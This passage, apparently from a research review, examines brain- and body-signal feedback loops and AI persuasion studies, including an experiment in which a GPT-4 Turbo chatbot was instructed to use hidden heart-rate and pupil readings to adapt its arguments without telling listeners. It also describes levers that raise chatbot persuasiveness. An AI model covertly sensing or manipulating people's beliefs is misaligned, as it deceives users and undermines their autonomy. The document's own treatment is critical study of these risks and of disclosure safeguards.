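A more recent system reverses the direction of control. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, start with a pattern of brain activity and search for a picture that produces it. Their objective is

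u* = the image u that maximises sim(f(g(u)), y_target)

Here g(u) is the EEG response to image u, f extracts features from that response, y_target contains the features the operator wants, and sim measures how similar the two sets of features are. The system searches for the image whose EEG features are most similar to the target features.

The difficulty is that nobody can calculate how changing a picture would change someone's EEG. The system has to try pictures and keep score:

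1. It begins with a random selection from a collection of 600 images and obtains an EEG response to each one.
2. It scores each response by its similarity to the target and slightly raises or lowers the running scores of the best images. With the published setting, an image with a running score of 0.50 whose response scores 0.90 moves up to 0.54, because the new result gets one tenth of the weight.
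3. It passes part of each good score on to images that look similar, including ones it hasn't yet shown.
4. It chooses the next images at random, favouring those with higher scores.
5. To go beyond the collection, it blends and alters the promising images and has an image generator draw new ones. A statistical model predicts from the results so far which changes are likely to help.

Most of the tests used predicted EEG responses, because recording real ones for thousands of pictures would be slow and expensive. The researchers trained models on existing recordings from ten people to make these predictions, which correlated with real responses at about 0.33. Because the recordings are noisy, even a very good model could not be expected to do much better than about 0.39.

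With this simulated EEG, the average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for the initial random images to 0.74 after one step and 0.85 at the best step. The last figure is inflated because the researchers picked the best step afterwards. The pictures themselves improved less. MindPilot's pictures resembled their target more than an alternative 67% of the time, compared with 48% for a baseline that performed at about chance.

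In a live test, ten people each memorised a target picture, then looked at a series of others while their EEG guided which ones came next. They rated how similar each picture was to the one they remembered, and the ratings rose over the ten steps. The software's scores also correlated with the ratings, but this analysis left out four of the ten people because of poor recordings. The researchers documented no numerical threshold for excluding them.

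Li and colleagues also ran what they describe as an emotion regulation test, which aimed to make people feel more positive. Participants rated each picture from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy), and the system used the ratings to choose the next pictures. Average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60. The feedback came only from the ratings, not from EEG, so the test provides no evidence that a system can use brain signals to steer emotion. It shows that a system can find pictures people rate as happier if they keep telling it how they feel. The researchers had also told participants the study's goals, which may have influenced the ratings.

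MindPilot's title refers to "brain modulation", but the live EEG test concerned the content of a remembered picture, and the emotion test used a slider. A persuader who wanted to improve someone's mood before asking for money could use the slider or track which pictures the person lingered on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that very different pictures can produce similar EEG responses, so a system could reach its target EEG pattern with a picture that meant something else to the viewer.

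### Chatbots that read their users

Language is harder to work with than jumps or pictures because its meaning builds up over a sentence. Mihić Zidar and colleagues tested whether their agreement decoder from the grid still worked in a conversation. An AI agent showed two volunteers ten scenes, such as a kitchen, and spoke six sentences about each one. Some sentences ended as expected (a woman chopped onions for the soup), while others ended oddly (a woman eating soup could taste the mold). If the decoder had transferred, its output should have dropped after the odd words.

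It showed no clear response to them. When the researchers ran it continuously on the grid recordings, its output fluctuated even between jumps. In a conversation, a system would therefore have to identify which moments mattered before it could interpret the signal at those moments.

The researchers also suspect that the two tasks measure different things. A jump goes towards the target or away from it, but a word can be surprising because of its grammar, its meaning or the situation. Neither task measures agreement in the everyday sense, since someone can expect a politician to promise lower taxes and still think the promise is foolish.

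Mihić Zidar and colleagues want to use such signals to help align language models with what people want, a process that currently relies mostly on explicit ratings. A reliable agreement signal would let a model learn from every sentence a user heard, instead of only the few the user rated. It would also give a persuader the measurement it most needs. The failure to transfer is therefore important, though two people are too few to settle the question.

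NeuroChat, the tutor that adapts to a headband's engagement score, avoids the timing problem by averaging over many seconds. Baradari and colleagues had 24 people use both NeuroChat and a version that didn't adapt. Both EEG and self-reports showed higher engagement with NeuroChat, but people did no better on tests of what they had just learned.

The EEG result is partly circular because the headband supplied both the signal that NeuroChat adapted to and one of the measures of its success. The participants' own reports make the result more convincing. The MIT Media Lab's project summary also notes that people who liked to learn by conversation and exploration found NeuroChat especially effective.

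NeuroChat increased engagement but did not measurably increase learning, even though the tutor was designed to teach. There is therefore no reason to assume that extra engagement would produce extra persuasion. Holding people's attention does give a chatbot more chances to persuade them, though, and a company that earns money from attention may not need anything else.

Some older systems did change an outcome. Baradari and colleagues describe *Pay Attention!*, a storytelling agent that raised its voice and used more gestures when a student's EEG suggested that their attention was slipping. Students remembered significantly more of the story. The agent changed its delivery but not its words. Memory for a story depends fairly directly on whether someone was listening, but belief depends on much more.

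The most detailed test of a chatbot that responds to emotion is a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Toward Emotion-Aware AI Agents* (Wei, 2025). Wei built a system called EmotivChat around a 14-electrode headset from the company Emotiv. Twice a second, Emotiv's software converts the EEG into scores for states such as excitement, interest and stress, using a method the company hasn't published. Emotiv says its excitement score is about 80% accurate.

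In one experiment, people worked with the chatbot to design a chair and a lamp. Each new image filled the screen for five seconds while the headset recorded the response. If excitement was at least 10% higher than in the previous round, the system kept the design and edited it. Otherwise, it wrote a new prompt and started again. A very high or very low interest score could override this decision, and the first two rounds always explored new designs. Everyone also used a version that recorded the same signals but ignored them.

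Thirty-eight people took part, and 31 had usable recordings. They rated the images half a point higher on a ten-point scale when the system adapted (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.91). The statistical model, which also included the object and the order of the sessions, explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings. The analysis appears to have treated hundreds of ratings from 31 people as independent, which makes the interval less trustworthy. Excitement was no higher with the adaptive version and depended mainly on whether people were in their first or second session.

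In the other experiment, 29 people brainstormed with a chatbot about working from home. When stress rose by more than 5% after a reply, the chatbot offered sympathy and a concrete hint, and when stress fell, it set a small challenge. Wei expected this to keep stress steadier, but it didn't. People still rated the adaptive version higher for teamwork and were more willing to use it again.

Interviews suggest why the text version did less well. Some people welcomed the hints, and one credited the chatbot with the idea of adding music, but others found them abrupt. One was puzzled when a suggestion suddenly appeared, and the countdown made another feel more stressed. A persuader who reacted to every dip in a signal could annoy people in the same way, or make them suspicious.

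It may be easier to adapt a message's timing to brain signals than its content. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Robotic Cognitive Alignment Enabled by Non-Invasive Consumer Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a proof of concept from Google Research, describes an AI agent designed to avoid interrupting people. It holds back messages while a consumer EEG device indicates high mental workload and delivers them when the workload returns to normal. If the rule were reversed, the same equipment would deliver a sales pitch when someone was too busy to think it over. So far the researchers have shown that the system can run, but not that the timing changes how people respond to a message.

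### Why real feedback needs a fake rival

*Evaluating Closed-Loop EEG Feedback for Simulated Prosthetic Vision in Immersive VR* (2026) compared training with live EEG feedback to training with fake feedback. Errors fell by 40% among the twelve people who received live feedback and by 45% among the ten who received fake feedback, so the first group's improvement is not evidence that live feedback helped.

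The study simulated the very coarse vision that an implant can give a blind person. Sighted volunteers wore a virtual reality headset that showed a desk as blurry spots of light, equivalent to the view from an implant with a 10-by-10 grid of electrodes. They had to turn their heads to find a named object. After each of 90 training rounds, a coloured screen showed how engaged they had been, on a scale from "Crystal Clear" to "Drifting".

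For twelve people, the colour depended on the ratio of beta to alpha and theta in their own EEG, the same measure NeuroChat used. The other ten saw the same screens, but with colours based on random values. This second condition, called a sham, works like a placebo in a drug trial.

| | Real feedback | Sham feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Error before training | 17.84° | 15.15° |
| Error after training | 10.66° | 8.29° |
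| Improvement | 7.18° | 6.86° |
| Average engagement score during training | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The real-feedback and sham groups improved by about the same amount, most likely because they were getting used to the strange images. The engagement score was no higher with real feedback than with sham feedback, and it did not rise over the six blocks of training. Without the sham group, the researchers might have attributed the improvement to the EEG feedback.

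The result shows how easily a useless signal could appear to work, but it doesn't show that EEG feedback is useless. With 22 people, the study could detect only a large difference. It lasted a single session, and people saw the colour only after each search. They also had to change their own brain activity, whereas an adaptive chatbot changes its messages without requiring anything of the user.

Participants' expectations can also mislead researchers. People who know that a machine is reading their brain may try harder or believe that it understands them. Wei hid the EEG scores from participants, but acknowledges that they might have noticed the adaptation and that their expectations could have affected the results.

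Adaptive systems behave differently from ordinary ones, and people may like the difference whatever triggers it. Wei's adaptive image tool could edit a design or start again, while the comparison version always followed one fixed routine. Participants said the adaptive version was better at remembering what they had asked for. A tool that sometimes edits the last design would give that impression even if it chose at random between editing and starting again.

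The coin toss would have been the right sham. It would have given both groups the same editing tool and left the EEG as the only difference. The other experiments leave similar alternatives open:

| Experiment | Compared with | What else could explain the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A randomly moving cursor | Very little, since reaching the target is an objective test |
| MindPilot's live matching task | Ratings of earlier pictures | Growing familiarity, or an expectation that the pictures would improve |
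| NeuroChat | A chatbot that didn't adapt | Changes in style that people would like at any moment |
| EmotivChat's image task | One fixed routine | Having an editing option at all |

Random values are the simplest sham signal, but they can make the real system look good by comparison. Real engagement scores drift slowly, so a chatbot responding to random jumps might seem erratic. Feeding it a recording from another person would preserve the way real scores change over time and remove only their connection to the user.

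### Following a preference and changing one

The cursor experiment is still the strongest result in this group, but the reasons it succeeded also limit what we can infer from it about persuasion. The loop worked for a narrow judgement that people made hundreds of times, about events with exact starting times, with a correct answer that didn't change. The Helsinki portrait experiment had most of the same advantages. Results became weaker or harder to interpret as researchers moved to conversation, where events are less distinct and the system can rarely measure the same judgement twice.

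The cursor also went where the viewer wanted it to go, so the machine was adjusting its behaviour to the person's goal. A persuader has its own goal and tries to change the person to meet it. Finding out what people already want can help with that, but a system can become very good at serving people's preferences without being able to change them.

MindPilot most closely resembles a persuader's setup, because the operator chooses the target and the pictures change until the viewer's response matches it. But in its live EEG test, the target was a picture the viewer had agreed to remember, so the viewer wasn't resisting. A person who disagrees with a message may argue back silently. Each failed attempt to persuade them may also make them more suspicious of the next, whereas a cursor's wrong jumps don't move its target further away.

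Researchers could add persuasion to these experiments without much new equipment. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a chatbot that uses EEG and eye-tracking to sort users into five states of attention. It would give distracted users a single bold message or a surprising fact, and overloaded users a short summary. The planned study includes debates in which 20 students argue one side of a controversial issue and then the other. But its stated aims are to improve engagement and performance and to reduce mental load, not to find out whether the students change their minds.

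The completed experiments measured jumps, ratings, engagement, stress, test scores and search errors, but none measured what people believed before and after. In the closest experiment to date, a chatbot argued with people while secretly using their heart rate and pupil size, but no brain signals.

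## A chatbot that argued using hidden heart-rate and pupil data

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when it secretly receives readings of the listener's heart rate and pupil size. They did not record brain activity, so the study can't show what EEG would add. But unlike the experiments in the last section, they asked people for their opinions before and after each conversation.

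### How the experiment worked

Researchers at Adelaide University recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40. Each person rated their agreement with 20 statements about AI ethics, education, the cost of living and social media on a scale from 1 to 7, then picked four on which they had a clear position. Each then had four spoken conversations, lasting six to eight minutes each, with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo. In each conversation, the chatbot argued against one of the person's four positions. Seventeen people spoke in Mandarin and seven in English.

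Everyone wore a virtual reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and eye cameras built in. Because the sensors were always there, nothing visible changed when the researchers started or stopped passing the data to the chatbot. In a conversation with sensing on, each turn went like this:

1. The headset recorded from the moment the chatbot's message appeared until the person submitted their reply.
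2. Software calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how much a signal varies, for heart rate and for the diameter of each pupil.
3. The model received these numbers with the person's resting averages.
4. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a tone to suit it and adapt the argument, without mentioning the signals.
5. The model replied in at most two sentences.

With sensing off, the researchers removed both the numbers and the instructions for using them.

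Each participant first had two conversations with the chatbot, one with sensing and one without, in an order that varied between people. Participants did not yet know that the chatbot could receive their readings. The experimenter then told them that it would now read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had two more conversations. Sensing was again off in one of these, although the participant believed it was on.

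### What changed

While the sensing was hidden, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Adjusting for which version people met first reduced the difference only slightly, to 1.34.

Wei and colleagues measured changes of opinion by comparing people's agreement with the statement before and after each conversation. They left out three conversations in which people started at the neutral midpoint, because the chatbot had no opposite side to move them towards. In the other 93, sensing was associated with 0.57 points more movement towards the chatbot's position (interval 0.06 to 1.07).

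| Change of opinion | Sensing on | Sensing off |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the chatbot | 25 | 12 |
| None | 16 | 28 |
| Away from the chatbot | 6 | 6 |
| Total conversations | 47 | 46 |

The researchers also expressed the result as an odds ratio. With sensing on, 25 conversations moved people towards the chatbot and 22 did not. With sensing off, the split was 12 to 34. The ratio of these odds is

(25 / 22) / (12 / 34) = 1.136 / 0.353 ≈ 3.2

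The researchers' statistical model, which accounted for each person having several conversations, also gave an odds ratio of 3.20, with an interval from 1.50 to 6.80. The proportions who moved were 53% and 26%, so movement was about twice as common, not three times.

These opinion figures, including the 0.57 points, combine conversations from before the announcement, when the sensing was hidden, and after it, when the sensing was disclosed. The researchers found no significant difference in the effect of sensing between the two halves, but a study of 24 people is too small to rule one out.

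The effect is also surprisingly large. The estimate of 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 7, which has six steps, is equivalent to 9.5 points out of 100. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that a much newer model with no sensor moved people by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale, on issues chosen because people had been relatively easy to persuade about them. If the estimate for sensing is right, sensing alone added three-quarters as much as that whole chatbot achieved. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, and the interval for sensing runs from 1 to 18 points out of 100, so the true effect could easily be much smaller than the estimate.

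### Feeling persuaded and changing one's mind

People can think an argument is good without changing their minds. One of Wei's participants found the chatbot's points "quite valid" but kept their view because they "already had a very strong opinion". Someone else might shift their opinion by a point without thinking much of the argument. Even the higher average rating, 3.75, was below the midpoint of the rating scale.

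Researchers disagree about how useful such ratings are. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dispute. Some studies have found that people who rate a message as persuasive are more influenced by it. Critics reply that the messages a group rates highest may not be the most effective. In defence of ratings, the paper cites a long-running trial in which anti-vaping advertisements that people found more persuasive left them less susceptible to vaping much later.

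In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues, 2025), a small humanoid robot talked to students about sleep and caffeine. For some students, software inferred an emotion from the words of each answer, and the robot chose one of eight versions of its next line to match. Students found this robot more empathic than one with a neutral script, but it didn't persuade them significantly more. The study could have missed a modest effect, because the comparison included only 34 students after the researchers excluded eight conversations with the adaptive robot for technical faults or poor emotional matching.

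This makes the opinion measure the more important result in Wei's experiment, but it is also the less certain of the two, because the lower end of its interval is barely above zero. People also gave their new rating straight after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

### What the signals could have told the chatbot

Researchers have been working towards this kind of system for at least twenty years. *Communication and Persuasion Technology* (2006) proposed sensing emotion from heart rate variability and voice pitch, so that future systems could choose a persuasion strategy to match. In a 2022 review, Spelt, Westerink and colleagues distinguished adapting to a person's physiological state from adapting to their physiological reaction. A health app might adapt to state by waiting until its user was calm, or to reaction by dropping a type of message that made their pulse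 jump. Wei's chatbot is closer to the second kind, because each reading began when its latest message appeared.

Heart-rate and pupil data can help a chatbot persuade only if the body responds differently to messages that work and messages that don't. The evidence for this is weak. In *Psychophysiological Measures of Reactance to Persuasive Messages Advocating Limited Meat Consumption* (2019), regular meat eaters watched a video urging them to eat less meat, in either forceful or gentle language. The forceful version made people angrier and more inclined to feel their freedom was threatened, a response psychologists call reactance. A persuasive system would benefit greatly from detecting reactance, but heart and skin measurements from the 56 people in the analysis did not differ between the two versions.

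The bodily measurements couldn't predict reactance on their own either. They helped only when combined with people's prior willingness to eat less meat, raising the share of variation explained from 11.2% to 20.1%. Even then the pattern was odd, because less reactance went with both a faster heart rate, which suggests arousal, and a more variable one, which suggests relaxation.

*Psychophysiological Reactions to Persuasive Messages Deploying Persuasion Principles* (Spelt, Westerink and colleagues, 2022) compared four classic techniques, including appeals to authority and scarcity, in messages about dental care. The study found no distinct bodily pattern for any of them among 56 people, but those who were generally harder to persuade had stronger skin and facial-muscle reactions. Similarly, *Exploring physiologic reactions to persuasive information* (Spelt, Asta and colleagues, 2022) found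 that among 70 people who watched another video about meat, those whose motivations were further from the video's aim became more aroused.

So strong arousal may be a sign of resistance. That could help a persuader who didn't know a listener's view, but Wei's participants stated theirs at the start of every conversation.

*Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience* linked people's bodily responses during a story to their later donations to charity, but did not show whether deliberately changing those responses would make people give more.

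GPT-4 Turbo received cruder numbers than most of the measurements in these studies. A pulse that climbs steadily from 70 to 80 has the same standard deviation as one that falls from 80 to 70, so the figure can't be used to distinguish excitement from relief. The recording also included the time people spent speaking, which itself changes the pulse. Some of the variation may therefore have reflected how long someone talked, which was already apparent from their words. Wei and colleagues call the signals ambiguous context and don't claim that the chatbot recognised emotions correctly.

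### The control that is missing

The version of the chatbot with sensing on also had instructions, which the other version lacked, to think about the person's state and choose a tone. Those instructions might make a model more persuasive even if the readings were worthless.

In the transcripts, the chatbot's style did change. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off. Its replies were about the same length in both versions, but conversations with sensing were about three-quarters of a turn shorter. In one reply with sensing on, the chatbot flatly asserted that relying on AI tools weakens students' critical thinking, while in one with sensing off, it defended AI art with two rhetorical questions in a row.

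A chatbot limited to two sentences per turn can make a fuller case if neither is a question. People may also tire of a debating partner who answers almost everything with a question. If either of these explains the higher ratings, a persuader could get the same benefit by telling an ordinary chatbot to ask fewer questions. Wei and colleagues note that rhetorical questions can affect how people process an argument, but they leave open whether the change in style made the chatbot more persuasive.

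The researchers had tested the instructions and the data separately before the main study, though for a different purpose. Five people supplied 63 remarks, each paired with a raised heart rate and the emotion the speaker reported. The researchers generated replies with and without the data, and with and without the instruction to use it. Four judges, who didn't know which reply was which, then looked for signs that the chatbot had adapted to emotion.

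| What the model received | Judgements that found adaptation |
|---|---|
| Data and instruction | 251 of 252 (99.6%) |
| Instruction only | 38 of 252 (15.1%) |
| Data only | 7 of 252 (2.8%) |
| Neither | 18 of 252 (7.1%) |

The instruction to use signals clearly didn't produce the same replies on its own. This doesn't show that the person's own signals made the difference, because the model was given no signals at all in that comparison. With another person's heart-rate and pupil data, it might have inferred an emotion just as confidently and adapted just as visibly. The judges were also looking for adaptation, and a reply can be sympathetic without changing anyone's mind.

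The experiment therefore needs a third version of the chatbot, with the same instructions but readings from another person. As with the sham feedback in EEG studies, borrowed readings would be a fairer test than random numbers. The possible results would mean different things:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Real readings beat borrowed ones, which do no better than none | The chatbot gains from responding to this particular person |
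| Real and borrowed readings do equally well, and both beat none | The instructions or the resulting style do the work, and the sensor adds nothing |
| Real readings beat borrowed ones, which beat none | Both the signals and the instructions help |
| Real readings do no better than none, and borrowed ones do worse | Wrong guesses put people off, and real readings only avoid that harm |

Such a study would need more people. In Wei's main comparison, the average difference in ratings was 0.79 times its standard deviation across participants. If real signals accounted for half of that difference and responses varied as much, a study with about 50 people would have an 80% chance of detecting the signals' contribution. Detecting a contribution to changes of opinion, where the effect was less certain, would probably take many more.

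The first or third result would be the clearest evidence so far that live sensing helps a machine persuade. It would also mean that a persuader could start with a watch or a headset's eye cameras, and a brain signal would have to improve on those. The second result would remove most of the study's support for the idea that sensing is dangerous, whether the sensor is on the wrist or the head. Nobody appears to have run this test or repeated the original experiment.

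### Telling people about the sensor

After people were told that the chatbot would read their signals, their average rating of its persuasiveness fell from about 3.0 to about 2.0. The advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which was no longer statistically significant. These figures imply that the chatbot's rating fell by about 1.5 points with sensing on and by about half a point with sensing off.

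The experimenter had told participants the same thing about both conversations, so suspicion of the sensor should have lowered the ratings of both versions. The sensing chatbot's larger drop therefore doesn't establish that people saw through the trick once they knew about it. The chatbot without sensing may have lost less because its ratings were already near the bottom of the scale.

The announcement also always came at the midpoint, so the study can't separate its effect from that of having already had two conversations. Average ratings rose slightly from the first conversation to the second, then fell sharply at the third. That pattern fits an effect of the disclosure better than gradual boredom, although the experimenter's interruption could also have changed participants' mood. To test this, researchers could tell a random half of the participants at the start and the other half only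 at the end.

People's opinions still moved towards the chatbot's position about as much in the second half as in the first. If that holds up in a larger study, disclosure would make people think less of a persuader without protecting them from its influence. But the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real decline in persuasion.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly varied what 1,500 British adults were told about a chatbot that argued for a policy. In the group that saw no notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. In a second group, which saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, it rose by 13.1 points. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they reported arguing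 back more in their heads.

The label probably failed because at least 98% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it. Wei's announcement may have had a similar weakness. The chatbot had openly taken the opposite side from the start, so people could already guess its aim, and they learned only that it had a sensor. One person said that during the chat "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

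Revealing the method did little to reduce persuasiveness in Carrella's experiments either. The researchers showed 1,767 people political advertisements, some matched to how open each person was to new experiences. A pop-up on half of the matched advertisements warned that the style seemed tailored to appeal to the reader. In the last of the three studies, matched advertisements scored 2.84 out of 5 for persuasiveness without the warning and 2.76 with it, while unmatched ones scored 2.65. The researchers suspect that some people took the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. These ratings don't show whether the warning affected anyone's politics.

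People can also know that a chatbot is promoting something and still not notice when it does. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers received an explicit warning and saw "Sponsored" labels beside promoted products. Nearly two in three still couldn't identify which products the chatbot had promoted.

None of these experiments randomly varied whether people knew about a bodily sensor. Judging by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result, the most promising notice would explain both that the system collects the readings and what it is designed to achieve with them.

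Wei and colleagues make three proposals for systems that adapt to users' bodily signals. A constant indicator should show when an AI has access to someone's signals and when it is using them. People should be able to turn the adaptation off without losing the service, and doing so should remove the instructions as well as the data, because the instructions may be what made the chatbot more persuasive. The system should also log which signals the model received and when, and which instructions were active. With this log, the text of the conversation and access to the model, an auditor could rerun a turn with different readings and see whether the chatbot would have argued differently.

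## What persuaders and content feeds achieve without brain signals

Chatbots already change people's minds using only the words people type, and video feeds hold people's attention using only what they watch and skip. A brain sensor would increase the risk only to the extent that it made these systems better at persuading people or holding their attention.

### How persuasive chatbots are without sensors

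*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 people each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Chatbots that knew nothing about the person moved opinions by an average of 8.5 points. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them almost 3 points more than the message did. Around 40% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained a month later.

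Newer models can persuade people better than skilled humans can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters, four of whom were world champions. The best experts could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far the AI and human persuaders moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

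| Persuader | Change of opinion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without limits, and 12 when the researchers restricted it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well.

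The AI did all of this without seeing or hearing the listener. Human persuaders said they relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or reflective listening in 71% of their conversations, but these were no more persuasive than the conversations built on facts. This is some evidence against the idea that a persuader mainly needs to read the listener better, although the humans also had only text to read. A chatbot speaking through earbuds would lose some of its advantage because it can't speak 294 words in a second, so choosing the right sentence might matter more.

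The AI was also better at raising real money. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost 15 pence more on average than those who had talked with professional fundraisers. But the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months.

Persuasion can also wear off within a session. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. People went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and with paid human persuaders 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, they went along with Claude 45.7% of the time and with humans 35.4% of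 the time. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders did not.

### What personal information adds

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the arguments in three ways. They gave the chatbot the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations labelled with personal details, or used those details to help select replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the 8.5-point effect, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points, about five times as much.

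Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) appeared to find a much larger benefit in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Their 900 participants debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2% higher odds than a human opponent of moving someone towards its side. The researchers also expressed this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding ties (1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644).

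This comparison changes both the type of debater and the information it has, so it is better to compare GPT-4 with and without the facts. The original paper called that difference significant, but *Author Correction* (2026) reported a calculation error. The facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so personalisation might have helped a great deal or not at all.

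Other results are just as mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. By contrast, *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that tailored messages from Sandra Matz and colleagues beat untailored ones across four studies. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Matz and colleagues that matched AI-written messages to people's psychological profiles.

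Meguellati's own experiments compared advertisements by AI and by people. When both were tailored to a personality trait, participants preferred the AI's version 51.1% of the time, which is effectively a tie. When both used general techniques such as appeals to authority or scarcity, participants preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. The researchers never compared tailored advertisements directly with general ones, so these results don't show which works better.

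The experiments differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results, including the kind of information they used to personalise messages. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that results vary because researchers personalise in different ways, and cites an argument that personality or moral values are more useful than demographics. For example, knowing that someone is a 45-year-old graduate barely helps predict which argument for a wealth tax would convince them.

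The strength of the untailored message probably matters too. In Salvi's study, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so picking the right point may have been important. A model that can make 37 claims is likely to include one that suits the listener even without tailoring. Wei and colleagues also limited their chatbot to two sentences per turn when they tested hidden heart-rate and pupil data. This limit might have made sensing look more useful than it would be in a longer conversation.

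Results may also depend on the topic. On issues where people held strong opinions, the personalised GPT-4 in Salvi's study had no statistically significant advantage over humans, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule one out.

Finally, researchers measure different outcomes. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that written explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often, whether those predictions were right or wrong. Their accuracy hardly changed, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the influence.

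### From fixed facts to changing reactions

Microtargeting may produce weak results because the same argument works best on nearly everyone. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, which found no benefit from tailoring GPT-4's messages, offers this as one explanation. If so, brain-based tailoring would gain little too, because even a perfect decoder adds nothing when there is no better message to switch to, as in the made-up campaign.

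Another explanation is that GPT-4 misjudged what people in each group believed, in which case better information about the individual could help. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defended the experiment against critics but agreed that it did not settle the matter. They expected other methods to find some advantage.

The small gains from microtargeting don't rule out larger gains from live adaptation, because a person's confusion or irritation can change with each sentence, unlike their age or party.

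In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested something close to live adaptation without any sensor. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how each reply would change a person's belief, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point effect of open-source models, but only 0.63 points to the 9.8-point effect of leading commercial ones.

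It is unclear how much of this came from adapting to the person. The selected replies from open-source models also contained more factual claims, which would help persuade almost anyone. A brain signal could be another input to the same kind of predictor, but it would help only if it added information about the next reply that the person's own words did not provide.

A persuader can also ask people directly how much they agree. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement after every message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people whose ratings the researchers grouped by pattern, 44 barely changed theirs. The other 40 shifted substantially, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partway back. A headband that needed several minutes of readings to become reliable could miss most of that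 change, but it could keep measuring without the constant questions that would make most people suspicious.

Language models may not yet make full use of what people tell them, so persuaders may be able to adapt better to text before they need brain sensors. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that models paid more compliments when users told personal stories and offered more evidence when they asked factual questions. But the topic and the choice of model affected the persuasive techniques they used much more than the user's style did.

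Records of past behaviour can also help. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) describes an online shop that used a language model to choose between appeals to urgency, value, popularity and novelty, partly according to how customers had responded before. Clicks rose by 12.5% and purchases by 8.3% compared with standard templates, so some of the gain may have come from better writing.

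### How a feed learns from watch time

A video feed adapts to its viewer without a conversation. The details differ between platforms, but a simple version works like this:

1. The system gives each viewer and each video a list of numbers. Viewers' numbers represent tastes, and videos' numbers represent how well they match those tastes.
2. It combines the two lists to predict how much of each video the viewer will watch.
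3. It shows a video with a high prediction, and occasionally one it is less sure about, to learn more.
4. It records what happens. Skipping after a moment might count as 0.05, watching to the end as 1, and replaying half as 1.5.
5. It adjusts the viewer's numbers according to the error in its prediction, and repeats.

Suppose a viewer has a score of 0.6 for cooking and 0.2 for football, and a video has 0.9 and 0.1. The prediction is

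0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.56

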